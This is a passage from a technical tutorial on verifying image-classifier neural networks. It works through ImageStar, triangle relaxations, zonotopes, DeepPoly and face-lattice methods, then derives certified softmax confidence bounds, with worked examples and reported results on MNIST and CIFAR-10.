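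In the example network, the filter turns the anchor into the values −1, 1, 2 and −2, and the generator into 2, −2, −1 and 1. The four units are therefore $-1+2\alpha$, $1-2\alpha$, $2-\alpha$ and $-2+\alpha$. Because the same $\alpha$ appears in all four, the ImageStar still encodes that the two upper units are opposites.

### Exact analysis by splitting

ReLU is linear only where a unit keeps its sign. For an unstable unit, the exact version of the method cuts the ImageStar in two. The upper-left unit, $-1+2\alpha$, changes sign at $\alpha=0.5$. One part receives the additional constraint $\alpha\le0.5$, and the unit becomes zero there. The other part receives $\alpha\ge0.5$, and the unit stays as it is. The upper-right unit needs no further cut because its sign is now fixed in each part:

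| part | upper left | upper right | lower left | lower right | margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0\le\alpha\le0.5$ | $0$ | $1-2\alpha$ | $2-\alpha$ | $0$ | $3$ |
| $0.5\le\alpha\le1$ | $2\alpha-1$ | $0$ | $2-\alpha$ | $0$ | $5-4\alpha$ |

The margin is 3 in the first part and falls from 3 to 1 in the second, which gives the exact range $[1,3]$.

Each unstable unit can double the number of parts, so a layer with $N$ such units can produce up to $2^N$. The number grows more slowly when few pixels vary. If only one pixel varies, $N$ units in the first layer change sign at no more than $N$ points, which makes at most $N+1$ parts. For eight pixels and 100 unstable units, the limit is about $2\times10^{11}$, which is far below $2^{100}\approx10^{30}$ but still too many to process. Later layers split the parts further.

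Max pooling also causes splits. Tran and colleagues give the example of a window with the values $4+\alpha$, 3, 2 and 0, where $\alpha$ ranges from −2 to 2. The first value is the largest if $\alpha\ge-1$ and the second if $\alpha\le-1$, so the exact method creates one ImageStar for each case. In the worst case, any of the four values in each window could be the largest, so $n$ windows produce $4^n$ ImageStars.

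### The triangle: one new variable instead of a split

The over-approximate version of the method never splits the set. It replaces the output of each unstable unit with a new variable $\beta$ and constrains $\beta$ loosely enough to include every possible output.

Suppose the input $x$ of a ReLU unit ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$. The output is never below 0 and never below $x$, which gives two constraints. For an upper limit, draw a straight line from the point $(l,0)$ to the point $(u,u)$. The graph of ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises, so between these two points it never goes above the line. The slope of the line is $u/(u-l)$, and the three constraints are

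$$\beta\ge0,\qquad\beta\ge x,\qquad\beta\le\frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

They enclose a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the graph. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, had already used these constraints in a verifier that he tested on handwritten digits. He computed initial values of $l$ and $u$ by interval arithmetic and then tightened them with linear programs.

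Both upper units of the example network range from −1 to 1, so their constraints are

$$\begin{aligned}\beta_1&\ge0,&\beta_1&\ge2\alpha-1,&\beta_1&\le\alpha,\\ \beta_2&\ge0,&\beta_2&\ge1-2\alpha,&\beta_2&\le1-\alpha.\end{aligned}$$

The margin is $4-2\alpha-\beta_1-\beta_2$. The upper limits on $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ add up to 1, so the margin is at least $3-2\alpha$, which is never below 1. Their lower limits add up to $|1-2\alpha|$, so the margin is at most $4-2\alpha-|1-2\alpha|$, which never exceeds 3. The method therefore recovers the exact range $[1,3]$ with a single ImageStar.

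This is partly luck. At $p=0.5$ the constraints allow any margin from 2 to 3, although the true margin is 3. This slack doesn't affect the lowest margin here, because that occurs at $p=1$, where both units are at an end of their range and the triangle allows only one output.

The triangle relaxation of a single unit can also be tightened. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja and Anderson (2020) derive tighter constraints by considering all the values that add up to $x$ instead of only $x$ itself. There can be exponentially many of these constraints, so their algorithms add them only when needed.

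For max pooling, Tran and colleagues require $\beta$ to be at least as large as every value in the window and no larger than the highest value that any of them can reach. In the window above, this gives $\beta\ge4+\alpha$, $\beta\ge3$ and $\beta\le6$. The upper limit is loose at $\alpha=-2$, where the true maximum is 3. Ehlers calculates an upper limit from the sum of the values, here $5+\alpha$. It is exact at $\alpha=-2$ but too high at $\alpha=2$, where it is 7 instead of 6. Since only two of the values can be the largest, an analyst could also write the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(1+\alpha)+3$ and bound the ReLU with the triangle. The resulting upper limit is $4.5+0.75\alpha$, which is exact at both $\alpha=-2$ and $\alpha=2$.

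Each unstable ReLU unit adds one variable and three constraints, so the description grows steadily instead of exponentially. It can still become large because each new variable needs a generator the size of the whole layer. Tran and colleagues calculate that 100 unstable units in the first ReLU layer of VGG19, a 19-layer network for photographs, would require about 2.4 GB of memory.

Finding the exact $l$ and $u$ of a unit also means solving linear programs. At 0.01 seconds per program, this would take about 10 hours for a layer of 224 by 224 by 32 units. NNV, the tool that implements ImageStar, therefore first estimates every range from the ranges of the variables alone, then solves linear programs only for units that might change sign. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* describes a relaxed version in NNV, in which a parameter sets how far the computed set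 may extend beyond the one from the triangles.

### Zonotopes and DeepPoly

A zonotope also has an anchor and generators, but each variable has its own fixed range, and no constraint links the variables. Adding up the extremes of a unit's terms therefore gives its range, without a linear program. The triangle does not fit this format, because the limits on $\beta$ depend on $x$. DeepZ, a verifier that Singh and colleagues published in 2018, instead uses a parallelogram. Its upper side is the same as the triangle's, and its lower side is a parallel line through the origin.

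For the two upper units of the example network, the output is then $x/2+e$, where $e$ ranges from 0 to 0.5. The $x/2$ terms cancel when logit B adds the two units, so B lies between 0 and 1. The margin, $4-2\alpha-B$, lies in $[1,4]$. The lower bound is exact, but the upper bound is too high because the parallelogram includes negative outputs, which ReLU cannot produce.

DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published a year later, gives each unit one linear lower limit and one linear upper limit in terms of the previous layer. It then substitutes these limits backwards, layer by layer, until they depend only on the pixels. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) describes a family of methods that work backwards in this way. The upper limit for an unstable ReLU unit is again the top of the triangle. For the lower limit, DeepPoly uses either 0 or $x$,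 whichever leaves the smaller area. In the example network both leave the same area, and using either one for both units gives a margin in $[1,4]$.

| method | margin in the example network | guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|
| interval arithmetic | [0, 4] | 0.5 |
| zonotope | [1, 4] | 0.731 |
| DeepPoly | [1, 4] | 0.731 |
| ImageStar, over-approximate | [1, 3] | 0.731 |
| ImageStar, exact | [1, 3] | 0.731 |

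The last column applies the two-class formula to the lowest margin. The analyses do not take this step themselves because they leave out softmax. All the methods except interval arithmetic certify the threshold of 0.70. The example network has only one ReLU layer, so an upper end that is too high does no harm. In a deeper network, it would increase $u$ for units in the next layer and widen their triangles. With the same $l$ and $u$, the triangle lies inside both the parallelogram and DeepPoly's shape, so in theory ImageStar should never be less precise on ReLU layers.

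### What varies in the brightening attack

Tran and colleagues tested the over-approximate version on three convolutional MNIST networks, which they call small, medium and large, with accuracies of 98, 99.7 and 99.9 percent. They used 100 images that the networks classify correctly.

The input sets come from a "brightening attack", which darkens pixels despite its name. MNIST digits are white on black when the pixel values are displayed directly, so a bright pixel has a lot of ink. Every pixel with a value $x_i$ of at least $d$ takes a new value between 0 and $\delta x_i$, and the others stay fixed. The thresholds $d=250$, 245 and 240 affect 15, 21 and 25 pixels on average. The values of $\delta$ are 0.005, 0.01 and 0.015.

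Even with the largest $\delta$, a pixel of 255 ends up no higher than 3.8. The attack therefore erases the brightest parts of the stroke except for a faint remainder, which varies by less than four grey levels. The original image is not in the set, because its bright pixels have values of 240 or more. A proof shows that the network still recognises the digit when these pixels are almost completely erased, but not that it does so when they are only half erased.

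(In the original version of the attack, pixels that are already close to the maximum can become brighter, so the set does contain the original image. Tran and colleagues use that version in a separate test on colour images.)

Each of DeepGO's boxes contains about $1.8\times10^{19}$ storable images, far more than the sets in this experiment. With $\delta=0.015$, an erased pixel can have only the levels 0 to 3, so 25 such pixels give about $1.1\times10^{15}$ images. With $\delta=0.005$, only the levels 0 and 1 remain, and 15 pixels give $2^{15}=32{,}768$ images, few enough to test one by one. DeepGO's boxes are also much wider. On a scale from 0 to 1, its eight pixels can change by a total of 8, while the 25 erased pixels can change by a total of less than 0.4. Proof rates from this experiment therefore don't indicate how ImageStar would perform on DeepGO's features.

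### Proof rates on the three networks

The table gives the number of images, out of 100, for which each method proved that the network keeps the correct class. Tran and colleagues call DeepPoly the polytope method.

| network | $d$ | DeepPoly, $\delta=0.005$ | ImageStar, $\delta=0.005$ | DeepPoly, $\delta=0.015$ | ImageStar, $\delta=0.015$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 250 | 86 | 87 | 83 | 87 |
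| small | 240 | 72 | 73 | 65 | 71 |
| medium | 250 | 86 | 99 | 65 | 99 |
| medium | 240 | 69 | 90 | 38 | 88 |
| large | 250 | 90 | 99 | out of memory | 99 |
| large | 240 | 81 | 99 | out of memory | 99 |

The two methods perform similarly on the small network, where ImageStar proves 71 cases and DeepPoly 65 with $d=240$ and $\delta=0.015$. On the medium network with the same settings, ImageStar proves 88 and DeepPoly 38. DeepPoly's rate falls steeply as $\delta$ grows, while ImageStar's hardly changes.

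DeepPoly was faster on the small network, where it took 54 seconds and ImageStar took 119 for $d=240$ and $\delta=0.015$. These times are probably totals for all 100 images, since ImageStar took only 0.74 seconds for a single image with a wider range. On the medium network, with the same settings, DeepPoly took 3,148 seconds and ImageStar took 2,462. In the five settings that DeepPoly completed on the large network, it took on average 16.65 times as long as ImageStar.

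The zonotope method proved nothing on any of the networks. For one image of a 0, with $d=250$ and $\delta=0.05$, it computed output ranges far too wide for a proof and took 93 seconds, while DeepPoly took 0.3 seconds. Tran and colleagues attribute both the time and the wide ranges to the many new variables the method introduces.

Those comparisons use Tran and colleagues' own re-implementations of DeepZ and DeepPoly in NNV, not the original software. A running time of 93 seconds is surprising for zonotopes, whose main advantage is speed. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) themselves call the zonotope algorithm very fast but very conservative.

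The original DeepZ did much better in the separate test on colour images. Of the 48 CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly, it proved 48 at $\delta=0.005$ and 44 at $\delta=0.015$, compared with 48 and 46 for ImageStar. At the larger $\delta$, DeepZ took 129 seconds and ImageStar took 468. The network and attack were different, so this does not overturn the MNIST result, but it shows that the failure on MNIST is not typical of zonotopes.

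More recently, Tumlin and colleagues tested the current version of NNV against a DeepPoly implementation from outside the team, in the verification library of MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB. They used an MNIST network with residual connections. Both tools verified all 25 images at every perturbation size up to 8/255, so the test cannot show which is more precise. At 1/255, NNV took 6 seconds and the MathWorks library took 10. At 8/255, NNV took 35 seconds, while the MathWorks library still took about 10.

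### Errors and loose bounds among the unproved cases

For 29 of the 100 images, ImageStar found no proof on the small network with $d=240$ and $\delta=0.015$. The network does not necessarily fail on these images, because the wrong class may score higher than the correct one only at outputs in the computed set that no image produces.

A small change to the example network creates such a case. Suppose the margin of A were

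$$\text{upper right}-\text{upper left}-2\cdot\text{lower left}+3.25,$$

with each unit taken after ReLU. The terms with $p$ cancel, and the margin is 0.25 for every shade of the centre pixel, so the network never changes its answer. But at $p=0.5$ the triangles permit the upper-right unit to be 0 and the upper-left unit to be 0.5 at the same time. The lowest margin is then −0.25, and the method can't prove that the class is safe. Splitting at $p=0.5$ settles the question at once.

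On the medium network with $d=240$ and $\delta=0.015$, DeepPoly left 62 cases unproved. ImageStar proved 88 cases in total, so at least 50 of those 62 were safe, and DeepPoly failed to prove them because its bounds were too loose.

By contrast, ImageStar fails to prove 13 cases on the small network with $d=250$ whether $\delta$ is 0.005 or 0.015. As $\delta$ shrinks, the input set shrinks towards a single image, the digit with its bright pixels completely erased, and the bounds become exact. The unchanged count therefore suggests that the network already misclassifies most of these erased digits. Running the network once on each of them would have tested this, but Tran and colleagues do not report doing so.

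An exact method can separate the two causes. In the *NNV* paper, Tran and colleagues checked a safety property on 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The over-approximate star method proved 32 of them safe and left 13 undecided. The exact method then showed that ten of the 13 were safe and three were not. The exact method took 470 seconds in total, compared with 19 for the over-approximate method.

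In the ImageStar paper, the exact analysis also found a real failure on VGG19. The input set ran in a single direction from a photograph of a bell pepper towards an adversarial version of it. At 98 percent of the way, the exact analysis found an image that the network classifies as a strawberry, while the over-approximate analysis returned "unknown". Both took a little over a minute. But on a slightly wider set at 50 percent of the way, where the network is safe, the exact analysis took 1,770 seconds and the over-approximate one took 197.

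Tools combine these methods. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), NNV first searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it attempts a proof with reachable sets, refining them step by step. Branch-and-bound verifiers likewise split only where their bounds are too loose. Hybrid zonotopes use on-off variables to represent many splits within one set.

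### Exact sets from vertices and faces

Yang and colleagues speed up exact analysis by describing each set through its corners. They use a face lattice, which lists every face of the set and records which faces contain which others. A tetrahedron, for instance, has 15 faces in this sense: four corners, six edges, four triangles and the solid itself.

A convolutional or fully connected layer only moves the corners, and the record of which face contains which stays the same. At an unstable ReLU unit, the method splits the set in four steps:

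1. Evaluate the unit at every corner. If its values have both signs, the boundary where the unit is zero cuts through the set, and every edge with one positive and one negative end crosses it.
2. Place a new corner where each of these edges meets the boundary, and build the new faces from them by following the record upwards from edges to larger faces.
3. Separate the old faces into a positive and a negative part.
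4. Add the new faces to both parts.

This method requires no linear programs, which take up most of the time in an ImageStar analysis. In the example network, the set begins as an edge with corners at $p=0$ and $p=1$. The upper-left unit is −1 at one end and 1 at the other, so the method adds a corner at $p=0.5$, where the unit crosses zero. The logits A and B at the three corners are (4, 1), (3, 0) and (2, 1), so the margins A − B are 3, 3 and 1. A linear function takes its lowest value over such a set at a corner, so the lowest margin is 1.

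The method can also trace bad outputs back to the images that cause them. It stores each output set with the part of the input box that produced it, listing the corners of both in matching order. For example, a threshold of 0.75 requires a margin of at least 1.099. On the edge from (3, 0) to (2, 1), the margin falls from 3 to 1 and reaches 1.099 about 95 percent of the way along. The matching input edge runs from $p=0.5$ to $p=1$, so the violations begin at $p\approx0.975$ and include every darker shade. The method returns this whole range instead of the single shade that a counterexample search would find. The exact version of ImageStar can do the same, because its variables still refer to the original pixels.

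The number of faces limits how many pixels can vary. A box with $k$ free pixels has $2^k$ corners and $3^k$ faces, so DeepGO's eight pixels give 256 corners and 6,561 faces. The 25 pixels of the brightening attack give about $8.5\times10^{11}$ faces before the first split.

Yang and colleagues did not test the method on MNIST. They used a CIFAR-10 network and 100 colour images, and varied the colour channels of one sensitive pixel by up to ε, which here is the size of the perturbation, not a tolerance:

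| ε | face lattice: safe / unsafe / timeout | ImageStar, over-approximate: safe | DeepZ: safe | DeepPoly: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 78 / 22 / 0 | 66 | 76 | 75 |
| 0.05 | 35 / 65 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 13 / 83 / 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 5 / 87 / 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At ε = 0.05, DeepPoly left 95 images undecided, of which 30 were safe and 65 were unsafe. On the medium MNIST network, by contrast, most of the undecided images were safe. How likely a missing proof is to indicate a real failure therefore depends on the network and the input set.

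Unlike on MNIST, ImageStar also proves fewer cases than DeepZ and DeepPoly at ε = 0.01. The difference probably comes from the looser limit for max pooling or from the implementation, since the triangle cannot explain it.

At ε = 0.01, the exact version of ImageStar gave results close to those of the face-lattice method, with 77 safe images, 22 unsafe and one timeout, but it took 27,335 seconds, compared with 5,241 for the face-lattice method. At larger values of ε, it exceeded the 128 GB memory limit. The face-lattice method's running time and number of output sets also grow quickly with ε. For one image, it produced 42,931 output sets in 49 seconds at ε = 0.02 and 2.7 million in 49 minutes at ε = 0.10, with only one pixel varying.

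Yang and colleagues therefore add a fast variant that splits fully only at the units that most influence the output. At the other ReLU units, it keeps the part with more corners and discards the other. With the strongest reduction, the analysis at ε = 0.10 takes 5 seconds and produces 143 sets. The network can actually produce every output in these sets, so the variant can find failures quickly. However, it cannot certify anything, because a discarded part may contain the lowest confidence.

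## Turning bounds on logits into a bound on confidence

ImageStar and most other set-based analyses bound only the logits. That is enough to prove that a network keeps the class, but not that its confidence stays above a threshold. The proof rates for the brightening attack don't convert into confidence certificates because they count positive margins regardless of size. An analyst who knows how large the margins are can get a certificate with one more calculation.

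### The formula and the threshold test

Let class 1 be the correct one, and let $d_j=z_j-z_1$ be the logit of competitor $j$ minus the correct logit, which is the margin with its sign reversed. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^{z_1}$ gives

$$c=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=2}^{10}e^{d_j}}.$$

Suppose an analysis has proved that $d_j\le u_j$ for every competitor and every image in the box. The exponential function is increasing, so $e^{d_j}$ is at most $e^{u_j}$, and the sum of the nine exponentials is at most the sum of their upper bounds. A larger denominator makes the fraction smaller, so for every image in the box

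$$c(x)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=2}^{10}e^{u_j}}.$$

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) build on this to derive tighter bounds in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. The same argument with lower limits on the differences gives an upper bound on the confidence.

With a single competitor, the formula reduces to the sigmoid of the guaranteed margin and adds no looseness to the bound. For the example network, this gave 0.5 from interval arithmetic and 0.731 from ImageStar.

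The certified lower bound reaches a threshold τ exactly when

$$\sum_{j=2}^{10}e^{u_j}\ \le\ \frac1\tau-1.$$

For τ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 1/9. If eight of the nine competing logits are so low that their exponentials are negligible, a margin of $\ln 9\approx2.20$ over the remaining one is enough. If all nine are equal, each can contribute at most 1/81, which requires a margin of $\ln 81\approx4.39$.

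| threshold τ | largest permitted sum | margin needed, one competitor | margin needed, nine equal competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.429 | 0.85 | 3.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 4.60 | 6.79 |

### Ranges of single logits

The same arithmetic also converts a confidence into bounds on the margin. At the image where DeepGO found a confidence of 74.36 percent in the 0, the nine exponentials add up to $0.2564/0.7436\approx0.345$. The margin over the next-highest logit is therefore 1.06 if that logit accounts for the whole sum, and 3.26 if all nine contribute equally. Ruan and colleagues give no logits for the other digits, so the margin could be anywhere between these values.

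The range given for the logit of the 0, [7.007, 13.403], isn't enough to bound the confidence in the 0, because the confidence also depends on the other logits. If the logit of the 0 is 7.007, the confidence is 99.2 percent when the other nine logits are all 0, and 10 percent when they are all 7.007 too.

Ranges for all ten logits are enough for a certificate. In the SHERLOCK experiment with 50 free pixels, the logit for the 5 stayed above 9.6 and no other logit exceeded 5.71. Every $u_j$ is then at most $5.71-9.6=-3.89$, and the formula gives

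$$\frac{1}{1+9e^{-3.89}}\approx0.844.$$

If a softmax layer follows these logits, the published ranges therefore already certify a confidence of 84 percent.

Bounding the logit differences directly gives a bound at least as tight as subtracting the logits' separate ranges. The largest value of $z_j-z_1$ cannot exceed the largest $z_j$ minus the smallest $z_1$, and the two are equal only if a single image produces both extremes. In the example network with $p$ between 0 and 0.5, logit A falls from 4 to 3 while logit B falls from 1 to 0. Subtracting the ranges gives a margin of at least $3-1=2$ and a confidence of at least 0.880. The actual margin is 3 throughout, which gives 0.952. The analyst can obtain the tighter bound by adding a linear layer that subtracts the logits and having the verifier bound its outputs.

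### Competitors that are strongest at different images

The formula combines the worst case for each competing class, even if no single image produces all of them. We can show this by adding a third class to the example network, with a logit C equal to three times the upper-right unit's value after ReLU. Logit C is 3 at $p=0$, falls to 0 at $p=0.5$ and stays at 0 for larger $p$.

| p | margin over B | margin over C | confidence in A |
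|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.705 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.665 |

Both margins have a minimum of 1, but the margin over C reaches it at $p=0$ and the margin over B at $p=1$. The formula uses both minimums at once and gives $1/(1+2e^{-1})\approx0.576$, while the true lowest confidence is 0.665. The formula therefore can't certify a threshold of 0.6, even though the confidence never falls below it.

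The bound can be looser when there are more classes. If each of the nine incorrect logits comes within 2.20 of the correct one at a different image and is far below it at all other images, the confidence never falls much below 0.9, but the formula guarantees only 0.5.

Splitting the box can remove the loss. For $p$ up to 0.5, the lowest margins are 3 and 1, both at $p=0$, and the formula gives the exact value of 0.705. For $p$ above 0.5, the lowest margins are 1 and 2, both at $p=1$, and the formula gives 0.665. The smaller result, 0.665, is the true minimum.

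### Convex bounds on softmax

A solver can avoid some of this loss without splitting by minimising the confidence over the computed set of logits, which includes the constraints that link them. However, softmax is not convex, so a descent solver may stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. Wei and colleagues therefore replace softmax with a convex function that never exceeds it. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so the solver's result is, apart from numerical error, a certified lower bound on the confidence.

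Their first construction, the exponential-reciprocal (ER) bound, starts from the sum of exponentials. Between its limits $l_j$ and $u_j$, the curve $e^{d_j}$ lies below its chord, the straight line that joins its two end points. Replacing every exponential by its chord can only increase the sum, and the reciprocal

$$L_{\mathrm{ER}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j\mathrm{chord}_j(d_j)}$$

is convex and never exceeds the confidence.

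In the three-class example, both differences range from −3 to −1. Both chords have the value 0.0498 at −3 and a slope of 0.159, so only the sum $d_B+d_C$ matters. Maximising this sum under the triangle constraints is a linear program, and the result is −3, at $p=1$. The chords then add up to

$$2\cdot0.0498+0.159\cdot(-3+6)\approx0.577,$$

and the certified lower bound is $1/1.577\approx0.634$. This certifies the threshold of 0.6 that the simple formula could not.

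The bound improves only because the two differences cannot both reach −1 at the same image. If they could, the chords would meet the exponentials there, and the ER bound would again be 0.576.

The second construction, the log-sum-exp (LSE) bound, works with the logarithm of the confidence. For two classes, this logarithm is a concave function of the difference, so its chord lies below it, and exponentiating the chord gives the bound. Wei and colleagues prove that this is at least as tight as the ER bound. At every point, the ER bound is a weighted harmonic mean of the lowest and highest confidence, the LSE bound is the geometric mean with the same weights, and a harmonic mean never exceeds the geometric one. (The last line of their proof prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

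They also construct upper bounds and compare both kinds with linear bounds from earlier work on transformers. In the two-class example network at $p=0.75$, where the margin is 2, the bounds are as follows:

| bound | lower | upper |
|---|---|---|
| linear | 0.826 | 0.901 |
| ER | 0.827 | 0.893 |
| LSE | 0.834 | 0.887 |
| true confidence | 0.881 | 0.881 |

For any number of classes, the ER bounds are at least as tight as the linear ones, and the LSE upper bound is at least as tight as the ER upper bound. The order of the lower bounds can change with more than two classes. Wei and colleagues then offer two LSE lower bounds. One uses chords over the ranges of the individual logits. In the three-class example it gives 0.552 at $p=0.75$, which is worse than the bound from the simple formula. The other, LSE\*, measures every logit relative to that of the class whose range has the highest midpoint.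 If that is the correct class, as it usually is when the confidence is high, LSE\* is identical to the ER lower bound. The largest of several valid lower bounds is also valid, so an analyst can compute several and keep the largest.

### Experiments on uncertainty estimates

Wei and colleagues tested the bounds on ensembles that average the probabilities of five MNIST networks. Each network is fully connected, with two hidden layers of ten units, and classifies about 94.5 percent of the test images correctly. For each of the first 100 test images, Wei and colleagues let every pixel vary by up to 2, 3 or 4 parts in 256. They used triangle constraints for the ReLU units and one of the convex bounds for softmax.

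They then bounded the worst values of two scores that measure the quality of probability estimates. Lower is better for both. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct digit. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the ten probabilities and their ideal values, which are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. On the unchanged images, the average NLL is 0.105 and the average Brier score is 0.048.

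| score | pixel change | found by attack | linear bound | ER bound | LSE\* bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 2/256 | 0.202 | 0.265 | 0.261 | 0.251 |
| NLL | 3/256 | 0.285 | 0.442 | 0.433 | 0.420 |
| NLL | 4/256 | 0.407 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.690 |
| Brier | 2/256 | 0.061 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| Brier | 3/256 | 0.073 | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.234 |
| Brier | 4/256 | 0.104 | 0.417 | 0.403 | 0.403 |

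(The ER column combines the ER lower bound with the LSE upper bound, because the solver did not converge with the ER upper bound.)

An average NLL of 0.105 means that the geometric mean of the confidence in the correct digit is $e^{-0.105}\approx0.90$. With changes of up to 4/256, the attack reduces this mean to 0.67. The LSE\* bound guarantees that it stays above 0.50, and the linear bound guarantees 0.48. The choice of softmax bound thus changes the guarantee by only 0.02, while the LSE\* guarantee is 0.17 below the mean under attack. Much of that 0.17 may come from the ReLU triangles or from the attack failing to find the worst images.

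The improved bounds take about 92 seconds per image, compared with 11 for the linear ones. Wei and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and present these times only as evidence that the problems are tractable. They also add the simple formula as a constraint in every run and never test it alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the convex bounds improve on it.

Wei and colleagues trained a second MNIST ensemble of larger networks on adversarial images, and its guarantees were much stronger. With changes of up to 4/256, its guaranteed NLL is 0.0326, which corresponds to a mean confidence of about 0.97. On colour images from CIFAR-10, the ER bound was tighter than LSE\*, although those networks classify only 28 to 43 percent of the images correctly.

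Softmax bounds matter more when softmax occurs inside a network, as in the attention layers of a transformer, because later layers can amplify the error in the bounds. Wei and colleagues tested three MNIST networks that use attention, each on 500 images, this time checking only whether the predicted class stays the same. For the largest network and changes of up to 4/256, the linear bounds certified 42 percent of the images and the LSE\* bounds certified 70.8 percent.

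### Thresholds as a condition for robustness

Some recent verifiers handle confidence thresholds directly, but use them to try to prove a property of all inputs in a large region instead of a small box around one image. Requiring every pair of nearby inputs to have the same class would fail, because two inputs on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* therefore requires the same class only if the network classifies at least one of the two inputs with a confidence above a threshold.

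If such a proof succeeds, a single run of the network with a confidence above the threshold certifies the class for every input within the permitted distance. The proof doesn't guarantee any particular confidence for those inputs, so it can't replace a certified lower bound on confidence.

The 2024 method estimates softmax from the margin $m$ over the strongest competitor alone. With $n$ classes, the confidence then lies between

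$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-m}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The paper prints the lower bound with a plus sign before $\ln(n-1)$, but it should be a minus sign. The two limits coincide for two classes but can differ by up to 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. With MNIST's ten classes, a margin of 1.10 would be compatible with any confidence from 0.25 to 0.75. The method is therefore limited to networks with two to five outputs. The formula with a separate $u_j$ for each competitor avoids this loss of precision.

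On a credit-risk network with two outputs, the method proved robustness for confidences above 0.75 in 45 seconds. On a three-output network that predicts reoffending, it proved that changing ethnicity alone cannot change the answer at confidences above 0.999, and it found a counterexample at 0.969. The softmax approximation left the range between these values undecided.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) replaces the softmax calculation with a condition on the logits. If the confidence exceeds τ, the predicted class's logit must exceed every other logit by more than $\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$, which is 2.20 for τ = 0.9. The paper's tool, TwoSafe, checks all inputs that meet this condition. The proof is sound because these include every input with a confidence above τ, though they also include some with less.

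The condition cannot be used in reverse. A margin of 2.20 over all nine competitors does not certify a confidence of 0.9. If the competitors' logits are equal, that confidence requires a margin of 4.39.

TwoSafe handles networks with up to 500 ReLU units, compared with 15 in the earlier evaluation, but Athavale and colleagues did not test it on MNIST. On an aircraft collision avoidance network with 300 ReLU units, where each input could change by 0.001, it proved the property in 182 seconds for a threshold of 0.99 and 6,742 seconds for 0.7, but timed out at 0.6. A higher threshold makes this property easier to prove because it exempts more inputs. Certifying that the lowest confidence stays above a threshold, by contrast, gets harder as the threshold rises.

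Athavale and colleagues also propose a weaker property that rules out only pairs of nearby inputs that receive different classes, both with high confidence. This is enough for a system that refers every low-confidence answer to a person. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) describes a similar use of thresholds for networks built from logic gates. A solver for logical formulas searches, to within 0.05, for the lowest threshold at which no pair of inputs violates the property.

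### Confidence and the probability of being right

A certified confidence of 0.9 can be read as a 90 percent probability that the network is right only if the network is calibrated, meaning that it is right on about 90 percent of the images to which it assigns a confidence of 0.9. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of images with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

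A certificate depends little on accuracy, as the example network shows. Multiplying both logits by 3 changes no prediction, so accuracy stays the same. But the margins now range from 3 to 9 instead of from 1 to 3, and the certified lower bound rises from 0.731 to 0.952. Dividing the original logits by 10 lowers the bound to 0.524. Scaling the last layer can therefore bring the bound up to a demanding threshold without making the network more reliable.

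The opposite manipulation, shrinking the logits, works for global properties with a confidence condition. If the logits are small enough, no input exceeds the confidence threshold, and the property holds trivially. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* acknowledges this problem for low-confidence networks but treats calibration as a separate field of research.

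A common way to recalibrate a network is to divide all its logits by a constant $T$, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on images not used for training. Each upper bound $u_j$ then becomes $u_j/T$, so the certificate needs no new analysis of the network. An analyst who wants the threshold to reflect accuracy should therefore recalibrate before applying the formula.

Even then, calibration describes an average over images like those used to measure it. Most images in a DeepGO box, with eight pixels set to arbitrary shades, are unlike any digit a person would write. A network can be well calibrated on ordinary digits and still be far too confident on these images.

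The certificate also assumes that the original class remains correct throughout the box. If class A in the example network stands for two dots and class B for a vertical stroke, the certified confidence of 0.731 at $p=1$ is in the wrong class.
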